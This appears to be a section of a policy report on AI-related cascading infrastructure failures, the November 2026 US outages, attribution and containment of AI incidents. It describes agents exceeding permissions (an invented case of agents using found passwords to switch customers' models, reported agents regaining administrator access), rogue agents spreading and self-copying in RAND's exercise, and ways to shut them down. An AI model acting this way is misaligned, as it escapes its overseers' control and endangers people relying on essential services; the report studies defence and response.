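Systems can also disrupt each other while each one does what its owner wants. One system changes something that others monitor, such as a price or the load on a network. The others respond, and the first system responds to them. Ordinary trading programs interacted this way in the Flash Crash. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the same danger in November 2026. The Bank warned that agents at different institutions could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash when they respond to similar information or to each other.

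Something similar could happen on a power grid. In their review, Thapa and colleagues describe a chain that begins when someone tampers with a demand forecast. The grid operator's software then schedules the wrong amount of generation, protective switches disconnect equipment, and the outage spreads to other systems. Automatic protection can make this worse if neighboring devices reinforce a disturbance they should dampen. The mechanism is plausible, but Thapa and colleagues do not present it as a recorded event, and they describe the evidence on such cascades as sparse.

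Older programs mostly react to a few numbers, so engineers can simulate them together if the owners cooperate. An AI agent can also react to news reports, emails and what other agents write. A false report of a fuel shortage might lead a haulage company's agent to order diesel early, a hospital's agent to fill its generator tanks and a trader's agent to buy futures. The orders would then create a real shortage. Before they used agents, these three organisations might have had no automated link.

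Agents might sometimes dampen a crisis instead. An agent that understood the purpose of the large sale before the Flash Crash might have stopped selling when prices collapsed and asked whether to continue. No one knows whether such agents would dampen or amplify a real crisis.

### Physical services lose what they need

A power cut can affect hospitals, water pumps and card terminals without any AI involved, as it did in the 2003 blackout. The effects are harder to work out when services depend on each other. For example, power stations need communications to coordinate, and communications networks need power.

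Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, worked out the mathematics for a simple case. Their model has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, and each computer needs one particular power station. Every station or computer must also stay connected to the main part of its own network. A cascade then goes like this:

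1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. With those computers gone, the computer network breaks into pieces. Any computer outside the largest piece stops working.
3. The power stations that needed those computers fail, and the power network breaks up further.
4. The process repeats until nothing more fails or almost nothing is left.

The result depends on how many links each station or computer has, on average, within its own network. A single randomly connected network keeps a large working part as long as that average is above 1, while two networks that depend on each other need an average of about 2.45. With an average of four links, a single network could lose almost 75% of its members at random before the large working part disappeared, but the interdependent pair would collapse after losing about 39%.

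The pair also collapses more suddenly than a single network, whose working part shrinks gradually to nothing. In two interdependent networks whose members have four links each on average, about 31% of the members still work at the tipping point, and slightly more damage leaves almost none. Well-connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, are less useful here because a hub may depend on a poorly connected member of the other network. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the loss of one power station blacks out more than half of the system.

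These percentages are not estimates for any real country. The model leaves out backup generators, repairs, geography and the overloads that drove the 2003 blackout. The follow-up also covers networks that depend on each other only in part, which is closer to reality. A hospital with a generator, for example, can run without the grid until its fuel runs out. Real dependence on the grid therefore grows during an outage as batteries run down and tanks empty, so a two-day outage can be much more than twice as bad as a one-day outage.

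AI mostly adds new ways to start such a cascade, but it can also add new circular dependencies. If a grid operator used a cloud-based model to plan the restoration of power, the model would depend on a data centre that itself needs power and a working network. Large data centres usually have generators, so the operator might lose its connection to the model before the data centre lost power. The sensible precaution is to have a restoration plan that works without the model.

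### How far essential services rely on AI

The best evidence comes from finance. In a British survey published in October 2026, 86% of 196 responding firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the respondents and questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*. The earlier survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that large, general-purpose foundation models accounted for only 17% of firms' uses of AI. The rest included older and narrower kinds of machine learning, so a bank that uses AI does not necessarily depend on a chatbot developer.

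American figures are much lower than British ones. In early May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms, 39.7% of information firms and 19.8% of all firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of the gap is probably due to the many tiny firms in the American survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, though the range of uses within firms was still limited. Very large firms matter most because a national disruption is more likely to start at a major bank than at a local insurance broker.

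Health care seems to use AI less than finance does. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares workers' self-reported use of generative AI in five sectors, including health care, and finds it highest in finance and professional services. Good figures for power and water are harder to find. The Census Bureau's article gives no separate rate for utilities, and Thapa and colleagues note that public evidence is uneven across infrastructure sectors. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* presents national data showing that AI use lags in industries that do physical work, such as transportation and construction. Power and water companies may resemble them, but that is a guess.

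These figures all measure use, not reliance. A bank whose staff use AI to draft emails could easily switch it off. A water company with only one AI system relies on it heavily if that system schedules the pumps and the people who used to do so have retired. Surveys can also miss AI that is built into a supplier's product or that employees use without permission. On this evidence, the failure of a shared model today would probably disrupt finance first and reach other sectors mainly through payments. For now, it seems less likely to directly disrupt power, water and hospitals at the same time.

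### What would slow the spread

Power plants and waterworks use many kinds of machinery, some of it decades old. AI can help attackers adapt methods from office computers to industrial equipment, but Thapa and colleagues stress that attackers still need to understand the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process and the particular site. These requirements are an obstacle for an agent that has to break into one plant after another, but not for a failure that arrives through a service the plants already share.

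**Isolated control systems.** Many operators separate the network that runs their machinery from their office network, which can stop or at least delay an intrusion. But an AI tool that advises on pumps or power lines needs data from them, and operators may open connections to supply it. A service can also fail while its machinery still works, as when WannaCry led hospitals to cancel appointments.

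**Limited computing power.** A large model needs specialised chips, so an agent that runs on one could not copy it onto a pump controller or an ordinary office computer. Smaller models need less computing power but are often less capable. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. An agent could instead leave its model on a rented server and send out commands, which defenders could try to block. Limited computing power makes an outage worse, though. If one provider fails and its customers all move to a competitor, the competitor may not have enough capacity for them.

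Slow adoption gives some protection against an AI failure spreading between sectors. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American firms used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. At that pace, most firms would still be able to work without it for some time. The protection is weaker than it appears from these averages because adoption is higher among the largest organisations, and it will shrink as more firms adopt AI.

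Requiring a person to approve each action slows both the spread of an intrusion and the reactions of one automated system to another, because an agent can't act faster than that person reads. This check works less well when the person is tired, rushed or used to the machine being right. Thapa and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant in an electricity control room that draws on manuals and incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that looks like normal procedure. An operator with too many alarms and too little information may well approve it.

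Approval rules can also slow the response. Requiring two managers to approve any change to a company's pumps makes it harder for an agent to do damage. But if the same two managers must approve switching the agent off, and one is asleep, the rule adds hours to T.

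## One day of failures with three possible causes

When several services fail around the same time, responders have to work out whether the failures share a cause or merely coincided. American officials faced this problem in November 2026. Although nobody found any sign that AI agents were involved, it took nearly three weeks to get a preliminary explanation of the most disruptive failure.

### The outages of November 2026

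The outages happened one after another between 12 and 17 November. The dates in this table come from Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and the Los Angeles Times, and the explanations are the most recent given by the organisations or officials.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email, for nearly 24 hours | A software defect, extra traffic and too few working servers |
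| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which halted departures nationwide for about four hours | A contractor's installation of a router |
| 13 November | Workday, a payroll and personnel service | A test of its disaster recovery site |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, which also delayed payments at other banks | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An unspecified internal update |
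| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Urgent security patches |

Microsoft's failure was a cascade within one company. A fix Microsoft deployed in July contained a defect that did no harm for more than three months. Then the company's systems moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto servers that also handled email, while nearly 14% of those servers were offline for an unrelated reason. When American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze. The system sent their work to the remaining servers, which froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reading customers'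 Microsoft email returned errors.

Microsoft had full access to its own records but still took about three hours to establish that it was short of servers and not facing a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

The halt to flights took much longer to explain. At about 3:30 pm on 13 November, the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. HeadTopics' *FAA Ground Stop Traced to L3Harris Router Failure* (2026) reported that the White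 House held an emergency meeting in the Situation Room while agencies checked whether the cause was an attack.

On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary account, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the router was sound and the contractor had configured it badly. He has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

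The three accounts agree that messages flooded the network, and none of them involves an attacker. In a precedent from January 2023, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about 90 minutes, then announced the following week that contractors had accidentally deleted files (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*).

These outages probably do not amount to a national-scale incident. Air traffic control and banking failed on different days, and each operator could mostly repair its own systems.

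### Coincidence or a common cause

On 18 November, senior officials told a House committee that nobody had attacked the United States. *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reports that Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, was "98% confident" that adversaries were not involved in the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the outages separate incidents but agreed that their timing should raise questions.

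Several experts were not satisfied. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked in the Los Angeles Times how companies could rule out a cyberattack without knowing the cause. T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, thought it "statistically improbable" that so many failures were a coincidence and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but did not rule it out. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

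Rogers's objection is strong in the first hours and weaker after that. Investigators can have good evidence that there was no attack before they know the exact cause, for example if the trouble began when a technician connected a router. They can then spend weeks finding out why the router malfunctioned.

The best evidence that the failures were a coincidence comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to MeriTalk (2026), CISA official Rob Karas said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's outages with those of the 52 weeks before and found them "up a little bit", but not significantly. If he meant the last full calendar week, the count left out the failures at JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. A count is also a poor measure of how large the outages were, and Karas described the flight halt and the Microsoft failure as big events.

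How unlikely six large failures in a week are depends on how often such failures normally happen, and Marlin gave no figure for that. Suppose, for illustration, that they happen independently and average one a week. The chance of six or more is then 0.06% in a given week, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 3%. If we instead assume an average of two a week, the chance over a year rises to about 58%. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few, so a fault in Marriott's app might not have made the national news in a quiet week.

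Separate failures can also come from a shared pressure, which falls between pure coincidence and a single cause. That pressure may be the rush to patch flaws found by AI tools, as Senator Warner suspected. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys cited in HeadTopics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026).

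There is good evidence that hurried patching caused one of the outages. AI had helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, and on 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch them immediately. Clayton said that the NSA's own network failed because some systems did not restart properly after such patches, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources for the same link. But the flight halt came from replacing an old copper line, and Workday's failure came from a safety test. Microsoft has not said what its July fix was for, according to WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Hurried patching remains a possible cause of some of the other outages.

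### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND had already run an exercise on a much deadlier version of this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, required no preparation and had different participants, who played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

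In the first turn, a large cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants had to discuss likely culprits and advise the president on a response.

The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Participants reconsidered their earlier advice and recommended new actions.

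In every run, the preferred response depended on who the participants thought was to blame:

- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

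Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually incompatible. The clearest conflict is over China, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The responses to terrorists and to rogue agents seem easier to combine, since both involve working with other governments, but they would have different targets. A coalition that spent its first week hunting for a terrorist group would give the agents another week to spread.

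The fear of further attacks made this harder. Participants said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. They also worried that other countries would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them.

In the second turn, participants had many more requests than answers. They wanted to counterattack but were not sure how, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China that diplomats would set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would depend on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy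 dangerous machines, but others replied that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and they did not reach agreement.

The exercise is weak evidence about how a government would really behave. The four groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 people in all. Seven were current or former senior principals, 10 were government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, and another had only one. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Its analysts picked out the main themes from written notes and did not publish votes or compare the groups with others that had better information.

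The design may also have produced some of the main finding. Participants given a mass killing with no known culprit and a list of very different suspects will naturally say they need to identify the culprit. The series is called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so they may have suspected an AI system from the start. The scenario also assumes agents far more capable and widespread than any in a known incident. The exercise does support a narrower finding, that people with relevant experience, given the same facts, wanted to treat China as an enemy under one explanation and as an essential partner under another. RAND planned to give future groups tools for rapid attribution, which would better test how much attribution helps.

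### An invented example: payments, hospitals and power

This example is invented. At 8 am on a winter Tuesday, three services in one country begin to fail. The system that approves card payments rejects most of them. Hospital scheduling software books patients into operating theatres that are closed or already full. Power dispatch software, which tells power stations how much to generate, issues orders that do not match demand, and parts of two cities lose power.

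All three systems use the same AI model to interpret incoming data. The same IT contractor maintains them, pays for their use of the model and logs in every night. There are three possible causes:

- **A state's cyberattack.** Hackers working for a foreign government stole the contractor's passwords months ago. Overnight they altered the written instructions that each system gives to the model.
- **A faulty update.** The model's developer released a new version overnight, and it often misreads numbers.
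- **Agents acting without instruction.** The contractor told its own agents to find savings in its office software. They came across the customers' passwords and, without permission, switched the three systems to a cheaper model that is not good enough for the work.

**After 1 hour**, nobody can tell these causes apart. Each operator sees only its own failure and probably suspects its own software. Payment engineers restart servers, hospital staff switch to paper records and the grid's dispatchers telephone the power stations. The government learns from the news that three sectors are in trouble. A minister could truthfully announce that there is no evidence of an attack, but mainly because nobody has had time to look for any.

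**After 6 hours**, somebody has compared the three operators and found that they share a contractor and a model. This narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause, because the operators would share both whatever the cause was. The contractor's account also appears in all the overnight logs, as it does every night.

A faulty update is the only cause likely to be clear this early. Customers in other countries, who have never dealt with the contractor, report the same errors, also starting when the new version came out. The developer restores the old version and the answers improve. This is roughly what happened with the CrowdStrike update in 2024. The company's chief executive named the cause and denied an attack on the day of the outage, according to WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages*.

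If hackers or agents are responsible, the developer finds nothing wrong with the model. Investigators look more closely at the logs and notice that the contractor's account changed some settings overnight. That suggests an intruder with a stolen password, and a hostile state is the obvious suspect. This suspicion is right only if hackers are responsible.

**After 24 hours**, operators have corrected the settings by hand and most services are running again. If hackers were responsible, investigators may have traced the changes to a computer outside the contractor's network and found hidden software that had been there for months. If agents were responsible, the changes came from the contractor's own computers. Someone has to think to ask for the agents' records, and the contractor may be reluctant to hand over evidence that could make it liable.

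The agents may also still be running. If they find the expensive model back in place, they may switch it again, possibly using a different password. This would look to responders like a determined attacker returning.

Even a faulty update can look suspicious, because criminals exploit the confusion it causes. Reuters' *Global tech outage disrupts industries, highlights risks of interconnected world* reported that CISA saw hackers using the CrowdStrike failure for phishing the day it happened. Investigators who found such emails might wrongly link them to the cause of the failure.

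**After 1 week**, if a faulty update was responsible, its developer has probably published an explanation, and customers are arguing about compensation. If a state was responsible, intelligence agencies may have connected the hidden software to a known group, but a public accusation could still be months away, as it was after NotPetya. If agents were responsible, the official finding may still be "unknown intruder" unless investigators have read the agents' records, which let them trace the agents' steps from their task to the passwords and the changed settings.

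| Evidence | When | State's cyberattack | Faulty update | Agents without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three services fail on the same morning | 1 hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The systems run but give wrong answers | 1 hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The victims share a contractor and a model | 6 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The contractor's account appears in the overnight logs | 6 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
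| The model's other customers fail too | 6 hours | No | Yes | No |
| Restoring the old version of the model helps | 6 hours | No | Yes | No |
| Source of the changed settings | 24 hours | A computer outside the contractor | No changed settings | The contractor's own agents |
| The problem returns after repairs | 24 hours or later | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Records show an agent choosing the change without an order | 24 hours to weeks | No | No | Yes |

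Real evidence would be messier than in this example. Skilled hackers could work from inside the contractor's network, and then investigators couldn't tell the causes apart by where the changes came from. They could also tamper with the developer's update, which would make the attack look like an accident for much longer. The example also makes the agents easier to identify, because they belong to a company investigators already have reason to question. Agents from an outside developer's test, like those that attacked Hugging Face, could take more than a week to identify.

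### How attribution works and what AI adds

In a conventional cyberattack, attribution usually proceeds roughly like this:

1. Investigators collect logs and malicious files and reconstruct what the intruder did.
2. They trace the connections back, often through rented or hijacked computers, and ask the owners for records.
3. They compare the tools, methods and targets with those of earlier attacks and look for a known group.
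4. Intelligence agencies add secret evidence, such as intercepted messages, and judge whether a government directed the group.
5. Political leaders decide whether to make an accusation in public.

None of these steps is certain. Groups copy each other's tools, and an attacker can plant clues that point to somebody else. A government may also know more than it can publish without exposing its sources, so outsiders have to take part of its case on trust.

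An AI system can leave extra evidence. If it runs on its developer's service, the developer may have a log of every request, with the time and the customer's account. Anthropic used such logs to investigate the hackers who used Claude for espionage. But the victim usually does not have these logs and may not know which developer to ask. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has logs of its use.

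The agent's operator may have a fuller record that includes the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the text it produced while reasoning. This can be better evidence than investigators normally get, since human hackers rarely write down why they took each step. Wijk and colleagues used such a record to establish what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to achieve. But an operator could delete or alter the record, and the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the agent.

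Records can be hard to get even when no AI system is involved. On 2 December, nearly three weeks after flights were halted, Duffy told senators that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs the government wanted. The company replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had started reading the logs on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. A dispute like this could delay attribution for weeks if the logs held the only evidence of an AI agent's actions.

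Investigators may also try to identify the model from traces such as the code it wrote, its typical mistakes or the pattern of its requests. They would then know which developer to call, but not who was responsible, because thousands of customers may use the same model. This method is less useful against a tool like ARTEX, whose users can switch models.

Even investigators who have the AI system may not be able to explain what happened. Karas's team at CISA recently asked an AI system to take apart a web application as a test. The system found a way to run commands on the target computer remotely, and three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how, MeriTalk reported. The testers knew who had run the system, when and why, but investigators in a real incident might not know any of this.

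The hardest question may be whether anyone intended the harm. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a way to tell an accident from an attack, and Smith and colleagues note that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks, and perhaps help from AI companies. Investigators would have to find out who ran the agent, what that person told it to do and whether the harmful action followed from the order. A government could order its agents to spy on a power company and see them cause a blackout it never wanted, or it could order the blackout and then blame the agents. The victims would lose power either way, but a sensible response to spying would differ from a response to a deliberate blackout.

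### Blaming a state wrongly or waiting too long

A simple calculation helps with the decision to accuse a state. Let p be the probability that the state is responsible, W the harm from accusing it wrongly, and D the harm from delaying a correct accusation. Accusing it now does less expected harm than waiting only if:

p × D > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + D)

Officials should be more than 90% sure if a wrong accusation is nine times as harmful as a delay, but 75% is enough if it is three times as harmful. Nobody can measure W and D precisely, but officials who use the formula have to state what they are comparing.

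W, the harm from wrongly accusing a country, could be enormous. RAND's participants regarded a Chinese attack of that kind as an act of war, so wrongly blaming China might start a war over a software fault. It could also end cooperation with the country whose help would be most useful against runaway agents. A correction might come too late because the accused government would already have responded to the threat.

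Waiting can also do harm. An attacker who sees no response may strike again, and allies may hesitate to help against an unnamed enemy. If people are dying, D grows every day, and officials need less certainty before making a public accusation. But a government can do much of what it needs to do without accusing anyone publicly. It can strengthen its defences, share evidence with allies and question the suspected government in private. These steps make D smaller, so officials can wait for better evidence before making a public accusation.

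Low probabilities still matter for lower-stakes decisions. Mullin's 98% confidence left a 2% chance that an adversary was involved, which is enough to justify keeping the logs and searching for an intruder, but far too low to justify an accusation.

The opposite mistake is to call an attack an accident. Operators might then restore their systems while the intruder still has access, and stop collecting evidence. After the JPMorgan failure, the Treasury and the main regulator of national banks contacted lenders within minutes to confirm that it was contained and was not a cyberattack, according to HeadTopics. One source said officials asked the banks to tell customers not to panic. The reassurance appears to have been correct, and it may have prevented a rush to withdraw money, but nobody could have completed a serious investigation in that time. A safer statement would describe what investigators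 have checked so far. Clayton partly did this when he limited his conclusion to "what we know today".

### Actions that make sense whatever the cause

RAND's participants looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning actions they would take whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the invented example, switching to manual operation and replacing the contractor's passwords would make sense under all three causes, and so would several other modest actions:

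- Operators copy logs and settings before they repair or wipe a machine, and ask contractors, cloud companies and AI developers to stop deleting theirs.
- One team lists the suppliers and recent changes at every failing organisation and looks for matches.
- Officials ask AI developers and the victims' contractors whether any of their agents were active in the affected systems.
- The government warns the public about fraudulent messages that exploit the outage.

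These actions can cause problems. Copying logs can delay repairs, and replacing a password can lock out the engineer who is fixing the system. Isolating a data centre could do serious harm if a hospital depends on it, so RAND's participants were perhaps too quick to put isolation in this category. Shutting down a shared model carries the same risk on a larger scale.

Whether freezing all software updates is safe depends on the cause. A freeze would prevent more damage from a faulty update, but if hackers were using a flaw that a new patch would close, it would leave that flaw open.

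## Containing the incident and restoring services

Responders can start to contain an incident (stop it from spreading or doing further harm) before they know who caused it. Possible measures range from cancelling one agent's passwords to disconnecting much of a country. Wider measures stop more of the incident but also interrupt more services that were working normally.

### Five containment measures

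The times in this table are rough estimates. They start when responders know which account, model or network to act on.

| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an agent's accounts | The organisation that issued them | Minutes | The agent's access through those accounts | The agent's legitimate work |
| Suspend a model | The developer or company that hosts it | Minutes to hours | Every agent that uses the hosted model | Every service that relies on it |
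| Cut off rented computing | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Copies of a model on those machines | Anything else the customer runs there |
| Isolate networks | Operators and internet providers | Minutes for one prepared site, perhaps days for a sector | Movement between systems and commands from outside | Remote control, updates and payments |
| Switch to a fallback | Each operator | Minutes to days, depending on staff and practice | Harm from the AI system's wrong decisions | Speed and capacity |

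Revoking accounts does the least damage, but it works only if responders find every account. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents regained administrator access through material that earlier agents had left behind. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices that would shorten the search. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA. An operator that missed a password could then still block the agent's traffic by closing the gateway.

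A developer can suspend one customer, one version of a model or the whole model. Finding everything to suspend can take much longer than suspending it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed six more days to find the last version of its research model. Suspension also doesn't remove what the agents have already installed, such as a hidden program or a scheduled command, which may keep working without the model.

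Cutting off rented computing is most useful when an attacker runs a copy of a model on a cloud company's machines. The company can switch them off without understanding the model, but it has to know which customer to cut off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a proposed framework for the most serious incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects a sudden jump in difficulty once an incident spreads beyond one data centre. Developers could deal with some incidents inside a single data centre, but one that had spread further would probably involve far more than two or three.

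Isolation can also cut people off from help, as it did during the Morris worm. A hospital that reaches its AI model over the internet would lose access to the model too, so isolation would affect that hospital in much the same way as suspending the model.

A fallback protects the people who need the service and makes all the other measures easier to use, but it doesn't stop an agent that is active elsewhere. In joint guidance on AI agents issued in May, CISA (2026) and five other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand told organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by the website TinyFish. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which operators limit an AI system's authority and connections from the start and keep a way to reverse its actions.

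### Shutting down a model that services need

Taking one infected computer offline usually deprives its owner of only that computer. Suspending a model that hospitals, banks and a power company all use could stop all of their services, causing the national disruption that officials wanted to prevent. Thapa and colleagues note that research on AI security often assumes people can test a model offline and see how it works. But operators of essential services have to keep them running, often with a model that a vendor controls and the operators cannot inspect.

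Suppose a country's hospitals and banks share a model that has started to issue odd instructions. Officials think there is a 20% chance that it is doing serious harm, and investigators need 12 hours to find out. Suspending the model for those 12 hours would cost $60 million in cancelled operations and delayed payments, whether or not it is harmful. Leaving it running would cost $200 million if it is harmful and nothing if it isn't.

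Officials could also suspend the model with a good fallback in place, which would halve the cost of suspension. Or they could let the model give advice but block it from taking any action, which in this example costs $15 million and limits the possible damage to $40 million. All these figures are invented.

| Choice | Certain cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at once | $60 million | None | $60 million |
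| Wait 12 hours | None | 20% of $200 million | $40 million |
| Suspend at once, with a good fallback | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| Block actions but allow advice | $15 million | 20% of $40 million | $23 million |

Without a fallback, waiting is better than suspending the model if the chance of harm is below 30%, which is the $60 million cost of suspension divided by the $200 million cost of the harm. With a fallback, that threshold drops to 15%. Blocking the model's actions is the cheapest choice if the chance of harm is 20%, but at 50% it would cost $35 million, compared with $30 million for suspension with a fallback. Officials therefore need to know before an incident which services have a fallback and whether anyone can block a model's actions without suspending it.

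The calculation leaves out deaths and assumes that officials know the worst case. They would not know it if an agent were spreading, which is a good reason to act at a lower probability than the calculation suggests.

Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, under which officials would use a drastic measure once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. The rule would keep them from shutting down a power grid over a minor fault. But a shutdown cannot undo past damage, so officials should compare the damage it would do with the damage still to come. If they followed the rule literally in this example, they would let a harmful model do $60 million of damage before suspending it.

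Automatic circuit breakers cut a connection when a measurement passes a limit, so they could act before officials have time to meet. A five-second trading pause of this kind helped end the Flash Crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as agents reacting to one another too quickly, because breaking the connection tends to end the problem. If an AI system is actively resisting control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

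Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system by default if the breakers themselves fail or are hijacked. That suits a stock exchange, but disconnecting a hospital's system is safe only if staff can take over. Responders would also need to determine whether an accident or an adversary caused the incident, which could take days. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to do this.

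### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer can suspend a model only on computers it controls or whose owners cooperate, so anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a private one can keep running it. According to an Arabic-language article in the newspaper Al Bayan, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's government admitted in a November 2026 report that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

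Other containment measures still work against copies. Large models need specialised chips, which many users rent, so cloud companies may be able to stop some copies. An attacker with enough chips of its own doesn't depend on cloud companies, however. Network operators can block the addresses that commands come from, and potential victims can fix the weaknesses that the agents exploit. These measures require many companies to act, probably in several countries.

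An AI system might also copy itself. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures, and say that ordinary tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough.

### RAND's assessment of global measures

If a hostile AI system had copied itself around the world, the five measures might reach only some of the copies. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined whether three drastic measures could work against such a system. He chose measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, quickly and worldwide, and assumed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the government.

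**Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions in space would produce pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers the effect highly uncertain because buildings and surge protection would shield a lot of equipment, possibly including the large data centres that matter most. He roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong pulses over even a tenth of the world's land. The pulses would also damage power grids and communications that responders need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. If responders knew which data centres were running the AI system, cutting their power would probably be better.

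**Shutting down the internet** could stop copies of the AI system from spreading and coordinating, but no single switch can do this. The United States would need to control many network companies at once, most of them probably abroad, or disconnect a huge number of cables and exchange points. Vermeer considers it more feasible to disrupt the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, but a capable AI system could use the addresses directly. Any of these steps would seriously harm finance, public safety and other services. They would contain the AI system without removing it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

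Developers could build specialised AI programs that spread by themselves and either use up the computing power a rogue system needs or find and delete the system. Vermeer calls these speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher adds that a program made to hunt a rogue system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

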